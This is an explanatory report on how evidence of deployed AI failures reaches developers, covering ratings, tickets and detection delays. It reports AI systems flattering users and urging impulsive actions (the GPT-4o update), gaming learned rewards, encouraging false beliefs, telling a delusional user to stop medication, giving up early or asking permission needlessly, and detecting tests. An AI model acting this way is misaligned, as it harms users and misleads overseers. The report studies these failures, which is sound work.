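# How evidence of AI failures in use reaches developers: the channels, their delays and their biases

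## From a failure in use to a fix: the stages and the arithmetic

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude keep failing after release, sometimes in ways their developers haven't seen before. A feedback channel is any route by which evidence of a system's behavior reaches its developers. Developers have eight main channels, seven of which begin with people outside the company.

Ratings and usage data come from the product, as users press a thumbs-down button, rephrase a request or stop coming back. Support tickets are users' private complaints to the company. Public complaints are posts on X, Reddit or GitHub. Bug bounties are payments to outside researchers for faults they report under the company's rules. Incident databases are public collections of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Journalists investigate particular cases and publish what they find. Academic audits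 are systematic tests of a deployed system by people outside the company. In log review, the developer's staff or software searches records of real use for signs of trouble.

### Why tests before release leave so much to find

Tests miss some failures that appear in use partly because tests cover far fewer queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 queries, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of finding one, and a service with a billion queries a day produces about 10,000 such answers daily.

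Jones and colleagues have a partial remedy. For each test query they estimate the probability of a bad answer, even when none has appeared, and they extrapolate from the riskiest test queries to the riskiest ones in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method works only for a behaviour that somebody has already named and written a check for, and it assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones.

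It is doubtful that tests before release resemble real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observes that most of these tests take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

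Developers can fail to test for a problem they have already thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed this risk for a while and the company was researching related problems, but none of that work had become part of the release process, so no release test measured sycophancy. The tests that OpenAI did run looked good, as did the A/B test, in which the company gives two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI launched the update even though a few expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off.

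### What has to happen between the failure and the fix

Before an AI failure can be fixed, someone has to notice it, attribute it to the AI system and have a reason to report it. The report has to reach the company and stand out from ordinary complaints. Then engineers have to find the cause and ship a fix. The process can stop at any of these stages, and usually nobody finds out that it did.

A fluent wrong answer is harder to notice than an answer to an English question that breaks into Thai. Automatic monitors give limited help. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. In generative AI services, engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents before any monitor did, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Some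 of the gap reflects immaturity, since almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, but it doesn't count a wrong answer delivered on time as a failed call.

Attribution means recognising that an AI system caused a harm or error and identifying which system it was. This is trivial for someone using a chatbot but much harder for someone whose loan application a bank turns down, because the refusal letter may not mention a model.

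Users then need a reason to report the failure, and many don't have one. Writing a complaint takes time and may bring no answer. Fortune (2026) found several heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, who said they had cancelled their subscriptions over its declining performance. When users cancel without giving a reason, the developer loses a payment and gets no description of the fault.

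Some reports also fail to reach the developer. A participant in one of the workshops for the study by Rao and colleagues could not tell where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security hole. Many people use a model through another company's product and complain to that company, so the developer learns of the problem only if that company passes it on.

A report that arrives competes with others in triage, the sorting of reports by credibility, severity and the team that should handle them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is one of the few detailed published accounts of this stage (a postmortem explains what failed, when the developer noticed and how it fixed the fault). The company wrote that the early reports were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on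 recent Claude Code quality reports* used nearly the same words about three other faults. Some reports are mistaken. In the Microsoft data, false alarms made up 11.0% of generative AI incidents and 3.8% of the others.

Finding the cause can be slow even once engineers believe the complaints. One of the faults in the 2026 account came from a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had sat idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the tool kept losing the reasons for its actions. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate than others, and they attribute many of the reassignments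 between teams to human reporting.

Developers often end up working around a fault instead of correcting it. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the severe AI incidents at Microsoft, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. With users waiting, on-call engineers tend to roll back to the previous version first.

### Detection delay and repair delay

Detection delay is the time from when a failure first occurs to when the developer recognises it as a real fault. Repair delay is the time from that recognition to a fix in use. In the sycophancy case both were short. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April 2025 and concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, a detection delay of about three days. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began rolling back to the old version, which took around 24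 hours. The repair delay was therefore a matter of hours if the temporary prompt change counts as a fix, and roughly two days if it does not.

Recognition is not always so easy to date. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a model that began mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but nobody was alarmed. A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time OpenAI traced it to a training reward, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, that had favoured answers mentioning such creatures. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but training of GPT-5.5 had started before anyone found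 the cause, so that model also mentioned the creatures. The company added an instruction to suppress this in Codex, its coding tool.

OpenAI measured this fault in November but did not consider it a problem until the spring. Under the definition above, the months in between count as detection delay. A company that dated detection from its first measurement would report the same events as a quick detection and a slow repair, so published delays depend partly on how a company dates detection.

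### How many reports a fault produces

A simple model puts the stages up to arrival into one line:

reports per day = N × p × v × a × r

N is the number of uses per day, and p is the share of them that the fault affects. v is the share of affected uses in which someone notices the fault, a is the share of noticed cases in which that person blames the right system, and r is the share of correctly blamed cases that lead to a report that reaches the developer.

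Because the terms multiply, modest differences in each can produce a large difference in the number of reports. Suppose, using invented figures, that two faults affect the same number of users. Users notice the first half the time and report 4% of what they notice; they notice the second 5% of the time and report 1%. If attribution is perfect in both cases, the first fault produces forty times as many reports. This is selection bias, in which the cases reported differ systematically from the cases that occur. A developer who ranks faults by the number of complaints will wrongly place the first far above the second. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a similar series of filters before an event enters a public database, and also say that the biases multiply.

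They also warn against inferring a trend from a raw count of reports, because the count depends on people's willingness to report and the amount of use as well as the rate of harm. From public figures, most of them OpenAI's, they estimate that American users had roughly 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025, so the number of bad conversations grew while their share fell from 60% to a third. The estimates are rough (they assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT), but in the formula's terms N went up and p went down, and a count of reports alone could not have separated the two.

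### How long a rise takes to show

Suppose that a developer normally receives b reports a day and that a new fault adds e more. If the ordinary reports arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Over t days the developer expects bt ordinary reports, give or take √(bt). The fault adds et. A common threshold for taking a rise seriously is three standard deviations, which chance alone exceeds about once in 740 checks. Setting et = 3√(bt) and solving for t gives

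t = 9b/e²

The numbers in this example are invented. A service has N = 1,000,000 uses a day and receives b = 3,000 ordinary reports. Users notice v = 10% of the failures, always blame the right system (a = 1) and report r = 2% of the failures they notice.

| Share of uses affected (p) | Extra reports a day (e) | Days until the rise shows (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 6,750 (over 18 years) |
| 0.8% | 16 | 105 |
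| 4% | 80 | 4.2 |
| 16% | 320 | 0.26 (about six hours) |

The ordinary count varies by about 55 from day to day, so 16 extra reports are hard to tell from normal variation, while 320 stand out clearly. The fault in 16% of uses is twenty times as common as the one in 0.8%, but the wait to detect it is 400 times shorter. The formula contains a square because extra reports grow in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with the square root of time. A signal twenty times weaker therefore takes 20², or 400, times as long to detect. Both shares come from Anthropic's record of a fault in Claude, which grew in August 2025 from 0.8% of one model's requests to 16% in the worst hour. The waits are calculated for the invented service.

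Under this formula, if users become twice as likely to report this particular fault, the wait falls to a quarter. If a more prominent button makes them twice as likely to report everything, b doubles along with e and the wait only halves. Watching the right slice of users can shorten the wait far more. According to OpenAI, the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. If reports of the 0.8% fault clustered in the same way, and ordinary complaints did not, a developer watching that slice would see the rise in about six days instead of 105. But someone has to pick the slice, and checking hundreds of slices every day would produce a false alarm every few days.

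Real complaint counts vary much more than a Poisson model predicts. Reports are not independent, because one popular post can prompt hundreds of people to write in, whether or not there is a fault. Weekends, outages and product launches also change the count. If the variance is ten times the Poisson value, every wait in the table becomes ten times longer, and the 0.8% fault takes almost three years to show. Slow drift is a worse problem because waiting longer does not help. When the normal level drifts by 1%, or 30 reports a day, an extra 16 may never stand out. Faults can also overlap. Both of Anthropic's accounts describe three simultaneous faults that affected different users at different times and together looked like a vague general decline.

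### Why one good report can beat the count

The formula gives every report the same weight, but some are much more useful than others. By the time the 0.8% fault shows in the count, the invented service has received nearly 1,700 reports of it. If just one had included the exact input, the bad output and the steps to reproduce it, an engineer could have tried it on the first day. If the fault then reproduced on demand, that would have established it, whatever the background level of complaints.

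Anthropic gives credit for finding and fixing the faults of spring 2026 to users who reported problems through the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. A direct report can also give Anthropic's engineers a case to examine that they could not otherwise have opened, because the company restricts their access to users' conversations, particularly those that nobody has submitted as feedback.

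The most detailed public complaint that spring came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she drew on an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions and nearly 235,000 tool calls (the steps in which the model runs a command or edits a file). Cases of the tool giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for permission unnecessarily had risen from zero in early March to around ten a day. This is much better evidence than a thumbs-down, though it does not establish the cause. Laurenzo dated the decline from about February, but the earliest change Anthropic later identified was on 4 March.

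Some faults are hard for even a careful reporter to demonstrate. Anthropic says that with one of its 2025 bugs, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so an engineer who tried a user's example once might have seen nothing wrong. Few users keep logs of thousands of sessions or know how to analyse them. Those who do are mostly software engineers, so faults in coding tools are more likely to get a report like Laurenzo's than faults in, say, advice about a divorce.

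## Ratings and usage data

Many chatbots let any user rate a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. This is explicit feedback, meaning a rating or report that a user gives on purpose. Developers also collect implicit signals, which they infer from behaviour such as rephrasing a request, replying with annoyance or leaving.

A thumbs-down records that a user disliked something about an answer. Unless the user adds a comment, it does not record whether the answer was false, rude, too long, or correct but unwelcome. A single rating is nearly useless on its own, so developers calculate the share of positive ratings for each model version, week or topic.

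Developers watch the positive share of the pooled ratings for sudden falls and compare it between two versions in A/B tests. They also use the ratings to train the model to give more of the kinds of answers users approved of. Training is the riskiest use, because a model trained on distorted ratings can carry the distortion into every later conversation.

### How few answers users rate

Google's programmers have an AI assistant called Cider Chat in their code editor, with rating buttons on every answer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) randomly sampled 372 developers who had made more than ten requests to it between 10 March and 11 May 2025. These developers sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%, which is roughly one rating for every two developers. As professionals using their own employer's tool,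 they had more reason than most people to want it improved.

Developers reacted to answers in their next message more often than they rated them. "This doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" is both a complaint about the previous answer and a new instruction. Nam and colleagues therefore used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label, on a five-point scale, the mood of every message that followed an answer. The model often mistook pasted error logs for complaints, so they added a step that removed the logs and labelled only what the developer had written. About 7% of all messages were labelled negative and 1% positive, which together is more than 13 times the share of answers with a rating.

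Two of the researchers checked 150 of these labels by hand, 50 from each category, reading each message in context. They agreed with the software 75% of the time: 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. About three quarters of all messages were labelled neutral, so if a quarter of those labels are wrong, the software misses some sentiment in almost 19% of messages, more than twice as many as it catches. Fifty messages are too few for a precise estimate, but the 8% is probably an undercount.

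Mood only weakly predicted which developers would stop using the tool. The researchers compared each developer's average mood over four weeks with whether they returned in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so mood accounted for about 2% of the variation. People stop using a coding assistant for many reasons, including a change of project.

A third of the conversations consisted of a single message, and the log looks the same whether the developer got the right answer or gave up. Mood also reflects what the user thinks of the answer, and a user can be happy with a wrong one. Nam and colleagues therefore recommend the method for finding conversations that people should read, not for measuring quality. It seems good enough for finding them, since on a service with a million messages a day, 7% would be 70,000 complaints, each with the conversation that provoked it.

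### Two different systems with identical ratings

Pollsters can estimate a whole country's opinion from only a thousand people because they choose whom to ask. Users, however, decide for themselves whether to rate an answer, and annoyed users are usually more likely to do so than satisfied ones. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance that an answer gets a rating depends on the quality the developer wants to measure.

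The figures below are invented. They are based on the generous assumption that users give a thumbs-up only to good answers and a thumbs-down only to bad ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Good answers | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of good answers rated | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| Thumbs-up | 160 | 160 |
| Bad answers | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of bad answers rated | 3% | 1.2% |
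| Thumbs-down | 600 | 600 |
| Positive share of ratings | 21% | 21% |

System A gives good answers 80% of the time and System B 50% of the time, yet their developers' dashboards show the same data. Both developers would be wrong to conclude from that data that 21% of their system's answers are good.

A short formula gives the full range of possibilities. Let q be the true share of good answers, U the number of thumbs-up and D the number of thumbs-down. Let κ (kappa) be the number of times more likely users are to rate a bad answer than a good one. Then

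q / (1 − q) = κ × U / D

With 160 thumbs-up and 600 thumbs-down, a κ of 1 gives a quality (q) of 21%, a κ of 3.75 gives 50% and a κ of 15 gives 80%. These counts fit any quality from 0.16% to 99.4%. Collecting ten times as many ratings would not narrow that range, because 1,600 thumbs-up and 6,000 thumbs-down fit the same range of κ and q.

This is less of a problem for monitoring, which depends on changes in the ratings rather than their level. If System A's quality fell from 80% to 75% and users' habits stayed the same, the dashboard would show 150 thumbs-up and 750 thumbs-down, and the positive share would drop visibly, from 21% to 17%. But if quality stayed at 80% and the company redesigned the buttons in a way that made satisfied users twice as likely to press one, the positive share would rise to 35%.

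An A/B test removes the effect of the redesign, because both groups of users see the same buttons. It does not correct for a new version that itself changes people's willingness to rate. Suppose a version of System A gives equally good answers in a warmer tone, and satisfied users therefore rate 0.3% of them instead of 0.2%. It collects 240 thumbs-up against the same 600 thumbs-down, a positive share of 29%, and wins the test.

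### Correcting the average

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), two researchers at Cisco, try to recover the true quality from ratings of this kind. Their method first sorts conversations into topics. Software turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the requests with similar numbers. For each topic, it counts the conversations, the ratings and the positive ratings.

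The next step is to weight each topic's average rating by the topic's share of conversations instead of its share of ratings. If people asking for help with code rate answers ten times as often as people asking for recipes, an ordinary average gives the coding answers too much weight. Reweighting corrects this, but the result is still biased because annoyed users within each topic rate more often than satisfied ones.

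To deal with those, the researchers fit a hierarchical Bayesian model. "Bayesian" means that the model starts from stated assumptions and revises them in the light of the data. "Hierarchical" means that it treats the topics as related, so that its estimate for a topic with a handful of ratings leans towards the overall pattern. For a topic with n conversations, m ratings and y thumbs-up, the expected counts are

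m = n × [q × r₊ + (1 − q) × r₋]

y = n × q × r₊

where r₊ and r₋ are the shares of good and bad answers that users rate. These are two equations with three unknowns (q, r₊ and r₋), which is the trouble with Systems A and B again. No statistical technique can solve them without a further piece of information.

Morandi and Viswanathan assume that users rate roughly 7% of good answers and are roughly 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. Both assumptions are loose, and their model includes few assumptions about quality itself.

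They tested the method on simulated ratings. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection, each with four answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They counted a score of 7 or more as good, which included about 62% of the answers. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who rated some topics more often than others and bad answers more often than good ones. The bias toward rating bad answers varied in strength by topic, up to a maximum they set.

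| Greatest value of κ in any topic | Error of the plain average (points) | Error of the corrected estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias against bad answers) | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The corrected estimate is off by 4 to 13 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the error of the plain average as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5. When users rate good and bad answers equally often, the correction makes the estimate worse, because it adjusts for a bias that isn't there. With a κ of up to 10, the correction improves the estimate greatly. At that setting, versions of the model without the assumptions about users were off by 22 to 33 points, no matter how elaborate they were.

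The test conditions favored the method. The simulation drew the rating rate for good answers from a range of 2% to 12%, whose midpoint is the 7% that the model assumes. In the main test, simulated users rated 17% of answers, nearly thirty times the share at Google. The researchers also dropped almost half of the answers because their prompts fitted no topic. In 50 repeated runs, the model's 95% interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 percentage points wide. The interval in the main test ran from 38% to 72%, which would be too wide to be much use to a developer.

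A real developer would also have to find the right assumptions. The paper suggests estimating them from the dashboard, by doubling the thumbs-up rate to get r₊ and dividing the thumbs-down by the thumbs-up to get κ. For the invented counts above, that gives 0.32% and 3.75, which are exactly System B's figures. The developer of System A would get them too. They match System B because the shortcut assumes that half of all answers are good, so its starting point always implies a quality of 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their margins are wide enough for any true quality between 30% and 70%. That range includes their test system, at 62%, but not System A.

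The paper opens with a real deployed system whose ratings suggested a quality of 34%, when the "recovered" figure was 83%. This case comes from an earlier disclosure co-written by Morandi, one of the paper's authors, so it isn't independent support. Ignoring differences between topics, the formula would require a κ of about 9.5 to produce this gap, well above the 2.5 assumed in the paper's model.

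A simpler remedy is to pick answers at random and have competent people grade them. Grading four hundred answers would estimate System A's quality to within about four points, without any assumptions about which users leave ratings. The Cisco paper recommends a small graded set as a check on the correction. Grading costs money, and privacy rules may limit which conversations people can read, but where grading is possible, it seems a much better use of effort than building a more sophisticated model of the ratings.

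### When ratings become a training target

Training on ratings can also teach a model to earn approval in ways that have little to do with better answers. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of this, covering fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted the characters to be engaging, so it trained smaller models to predict whether a user would respond to a given answer by continuing the chat within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up.

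Such a prediction can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a developer has the model write answers, scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. At first the predictions of thumbs-up and of continued chat looked promising, since they largely agreed with a separate model trained on the judgements of paid annotators. Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided against using them as a direct reward, having found four biases:

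- Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the concrete answer that comes later. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore prefers a long answer now to a useful question first.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are saying thank you and good night. The prediction model learns to reward pleasantries, and with them flattery.
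- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs by task. Romantic role-play and image generation, for example, have different ratios, so the prediction model can score an answer by recognising the task without judging the answer at all.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the rating, and the prediction model gives that mood too much weight compared with the latest answer.

The paper describes these biases but does not measure their size. They still matter because the Cisco correction would miss most of them. It can allow for differences between topics, but not for when in a conversation a user rates. Meta used the predictions only as one factor in ranking candidate answers for its training data.

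Meta's twelfth version failed in a related way. Its main reward came from the model trained on annotators' preferences. Before release, that model scored the new version above the old one 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, while successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. In the A/B test, one measure of use barely moved (up 0.05%) and the other fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the new version's reward-model scores in ways that did not please people. The new version also used far more emojis. A second score, based on internal conversations, had dropped to 43.7%, and Meta now treats a wide gap between the two scores, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

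The A/B test revealed this fault because it measured behaviour that the reward model had only predicted. Meta usually tests each version on 10% of its traffic for a week, measuring how regularly and how much people use the characters. Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved on what came before by these measures. A week of heavier use shows that people enjoyed the characters, but not whether the chats did them any good over a year.

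### High ratings for answers that may harm the user

Some answers may be bad for users who like them very much. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that classifies and summarises conversations without showing them to staff. They searched for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential. Claude may encourage a false belief, for instance by agreeing that the government is persecuting the user. The user may leave a moral judgement to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person. The user may also leave a personal decision or action to Claude, as when someone sends a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

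Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three forms appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

The ratings came from a different sample, of more than 500,000 interactions between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared the thumbs-up rate of the flagged interactions with the rate for all rated interactions. For each of the three forms, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a thumbs-up rate above this baseline, and the same was true in every subject area. A developer would therefore find these failures less often among thumbs-down interactions than among thumbs-up ones.

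The researchers also identified interactions with signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below the baseline where users had handed over a judgement or an action, probably because the signs of harm were often expressions of regret ("it wasn't me"). Ratings were again above the baseline where users had adopted a false belief, as one would expect from people who still held it.

This is a bigger problem than missing ratings, because the arithmetic for Systems A and B depended on bad answers attracting thumbs-downs, and here many of them seem to attract thumbs-ups. Reweighting topics or guessing κ cannot correct ratings that are positive when they should be negative.

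This evidence is limited because each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. People who confide in a chatbot may simply give more positive ratings. The flags also came from another Claude model. On a test set, its severity ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The term "potential" also covers many conversations in which nothing went wrong.

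Rated conversations are also an unreliable source for trends. The share of flagged interactions in the sample rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. Claude may have got worse in this respect. Or it may have made fewer plain mistakes, so that users sent fewer ratings about mistakes and flagged interactions made up a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues mention both possibilities, along with others such as users growing more willing to confide, but can't determine which explains the rise.

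Whether this preference reaches the model depends on how a company uses the ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts written to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Claude wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model chose among them. Choosing from more replies changed the rate of disempowering ones little. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it evidently neither reproduced the users' preference, as the raw thumbs data would suggest, nor corrected for it.

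### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of ratings misleading a developer is OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The ratings misled OpenAI first in training and then in the A/B test.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased it further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also added to the effect in some cases. OpenAI describes this as an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the ratings from the other changes, so the evidence does not show that the ratings alone caused the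 problem.

The new version did more than flatter. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and a small A/B test. The A/B test counted thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI had used users' approval to help train the model and then to help evaluate it. A model trained to win thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has improved in other ways. The favourable result was therefore much weaker evidence of improvement than it would have been for an update trained without ratings.

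OpenAI overruled the doubts of its expert testers, the one part of the process that did not depend on ratings or prepared test questions. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the vague unease of a few experts and a good result from real users, and it went with the users. It later called this "the wrong call", but the decision must have seemed reasonable at the time, since companies run A/B tests precisely to avoid relying on their staff's hunches.

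After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback and recognised the fault in about three days. It has not said which of the two was decisive.

General release revealed within days what the A/B test had missed, partly because the audience was far larger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the affair. In it, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Someone may well give a thumbs-up to one flattering answer but find the tenth unbearable. Ratings of single answers can't capture that change, and OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

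OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. It also planned an optional early phase for some releases, in which volunteers would try the model and give direct feedback. It said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. That weighting should help with flattery that users tire of, but it would do less for the people in Anthropic's data who had come to believe something false and were still pleased with the conversation.

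### What users notice and automated judges miss

After a failure like this, having a second AI model grade the answers would not fully replace user feedback. Automated judges are cheap and can grade every answer instead of 0.6% of them, but *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that they overlook faults that users have pointed out. The study examined what people type when an answer is wrong and did not include thumbs ratings.

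The researchers began with good answers to 500 difficult questions, many of them about software or mathematics. They had a model write four faulty versions of each answer, each with a different kind of fault, which made 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, the model changed a database command that should delete inactive users so that it deleted all users. The model also wrote a complaint that a user might make about each faulty answer. Other models then tried to improve the faulty answers, once with the complaint and once without it. The researchers did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

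| Source of the complaint | Model making the revision | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults | Qwen3-8B (small) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

A model does better when told what is wrong, but a judge that doesn't see the complaint can miss the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare a revision made with the complaint and one made without it, without showing it the complaint. They looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the fault. With the large model's revisions, the judge chose the fixed answer in 54.6% of cases for planted faults and only 34% for real conversations. In the rest, it called a tie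 or preferred the answer that was still wrong. With the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer in 80.9% and 54% of cases.

The results for real conversations are less reliable. Another automated judge, which did see the complaint, decided whether a revision had fixed the fault. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they agreed with it well on planted faults (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). This low agreement means the 34% may be partly due to misjudged revisions. The 54.6% is more reliable, and it is a poor result for a judge whose verdicts might decide which version of a model people get.

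Developers also need to filter written complaints. The researchers extracted negative feedback from real conversations, and their filter kept only 47.9% of it as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest was personal, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan. Training on every such correction would teach the model to apply one user's preferences to everyone.

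Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge the small model's revisions, and divided the planted faults by whether Gemini 3 Flash had managed to fix them by itself. It picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time for faults it had fixed by itself, but 72.2% of the time for those where it had needed the complaint. An automated judge is thus less reliable on faults that a similar model cannot find unaided, which are also the faults developers most need users to report.

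## Support tickets and public complaints

Users can also describe failures to a developer, either privately, through support tickets and in-product reports, or publicly, on sites such as X, Reddit, Hacker News and GitHub.

### What a ticket contains

In a good ticket, the user describes what they asked for, what the system did and when. The company can usually add the user's plan, the model and the software version from its own records, so an engineer can check what several complainants have in common. A report sent from inside the product can also give engineers access to the conversation. Claude Code users send one by typing a command, given as /bug in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem and /feedback in its 2026 postmortem.

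Support staff first sort tickets by type of problem. They can refund a double charge themselves, but they have to send a crash to engineers and a dangerous answer to a safety team. Complaints about how a model behaves are harder to place, because people expect a language model to be wrong sometimes. *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a file of consumer complaints that the news site FedScoop obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission, includes one from a user who had written to OpenAI that ChatGPT framed its answers to hook readers emotionally. The user said support blamed hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things, although the complaint was about manipulation. If support filed it under hallucination, anyone who later searched the tickets for manipulation would have missed it.

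Neither of Anthropic's postmortems gives the number of reports received or how long users waited for an answer, and no large AI developer appears to publish such figures regularly. The share of dissatisfied users who complain is also unknown. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between customers who leave ("exit") and those who complain ("voice"). Users can easily leave a monthly subscription when several rivals sell similar products, so there is little reason to expect most unhappy users to complain.

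### Who gets an answer

Large business customers are the most likely to be heard, since each brings in a lot of money and many have a contact at the developer. In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained that a new default setting had made the tool worse. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that Anthropic would test a higher setting for its Teams and Enterprise customers. Other users could change the setting themselves. Anthropic later raised the default for everyone.

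In a complaint to the FTC, a free user described a similar order of priority at OpenAI. The user said that OpenAI removed GPT-4o and other older models from the free and Plus plans on 8 August 2025, restored GPT-4o for paying customers on 13 August and left free users with the new GPT-5.

Paying customers do not always get an answer either. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* quotes a subscriber to a $100-a-month Claude plan who said they could hardly start a new chat and that support had not answered repeated messages. The article covers about 200 complaints against AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Grok's developer, xAI. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reports on 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly a year, obtained through a separate request to the FTC. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, or about 7.5 million for each complaint.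 Neither outlet could verify the complaints.

Some of the people who wrote to the FTC had been unable to reach OpenAI. In March 2025 a mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number. She wasn't the user, so she had no thumbs-down button, and her son was in no state to report the problem.

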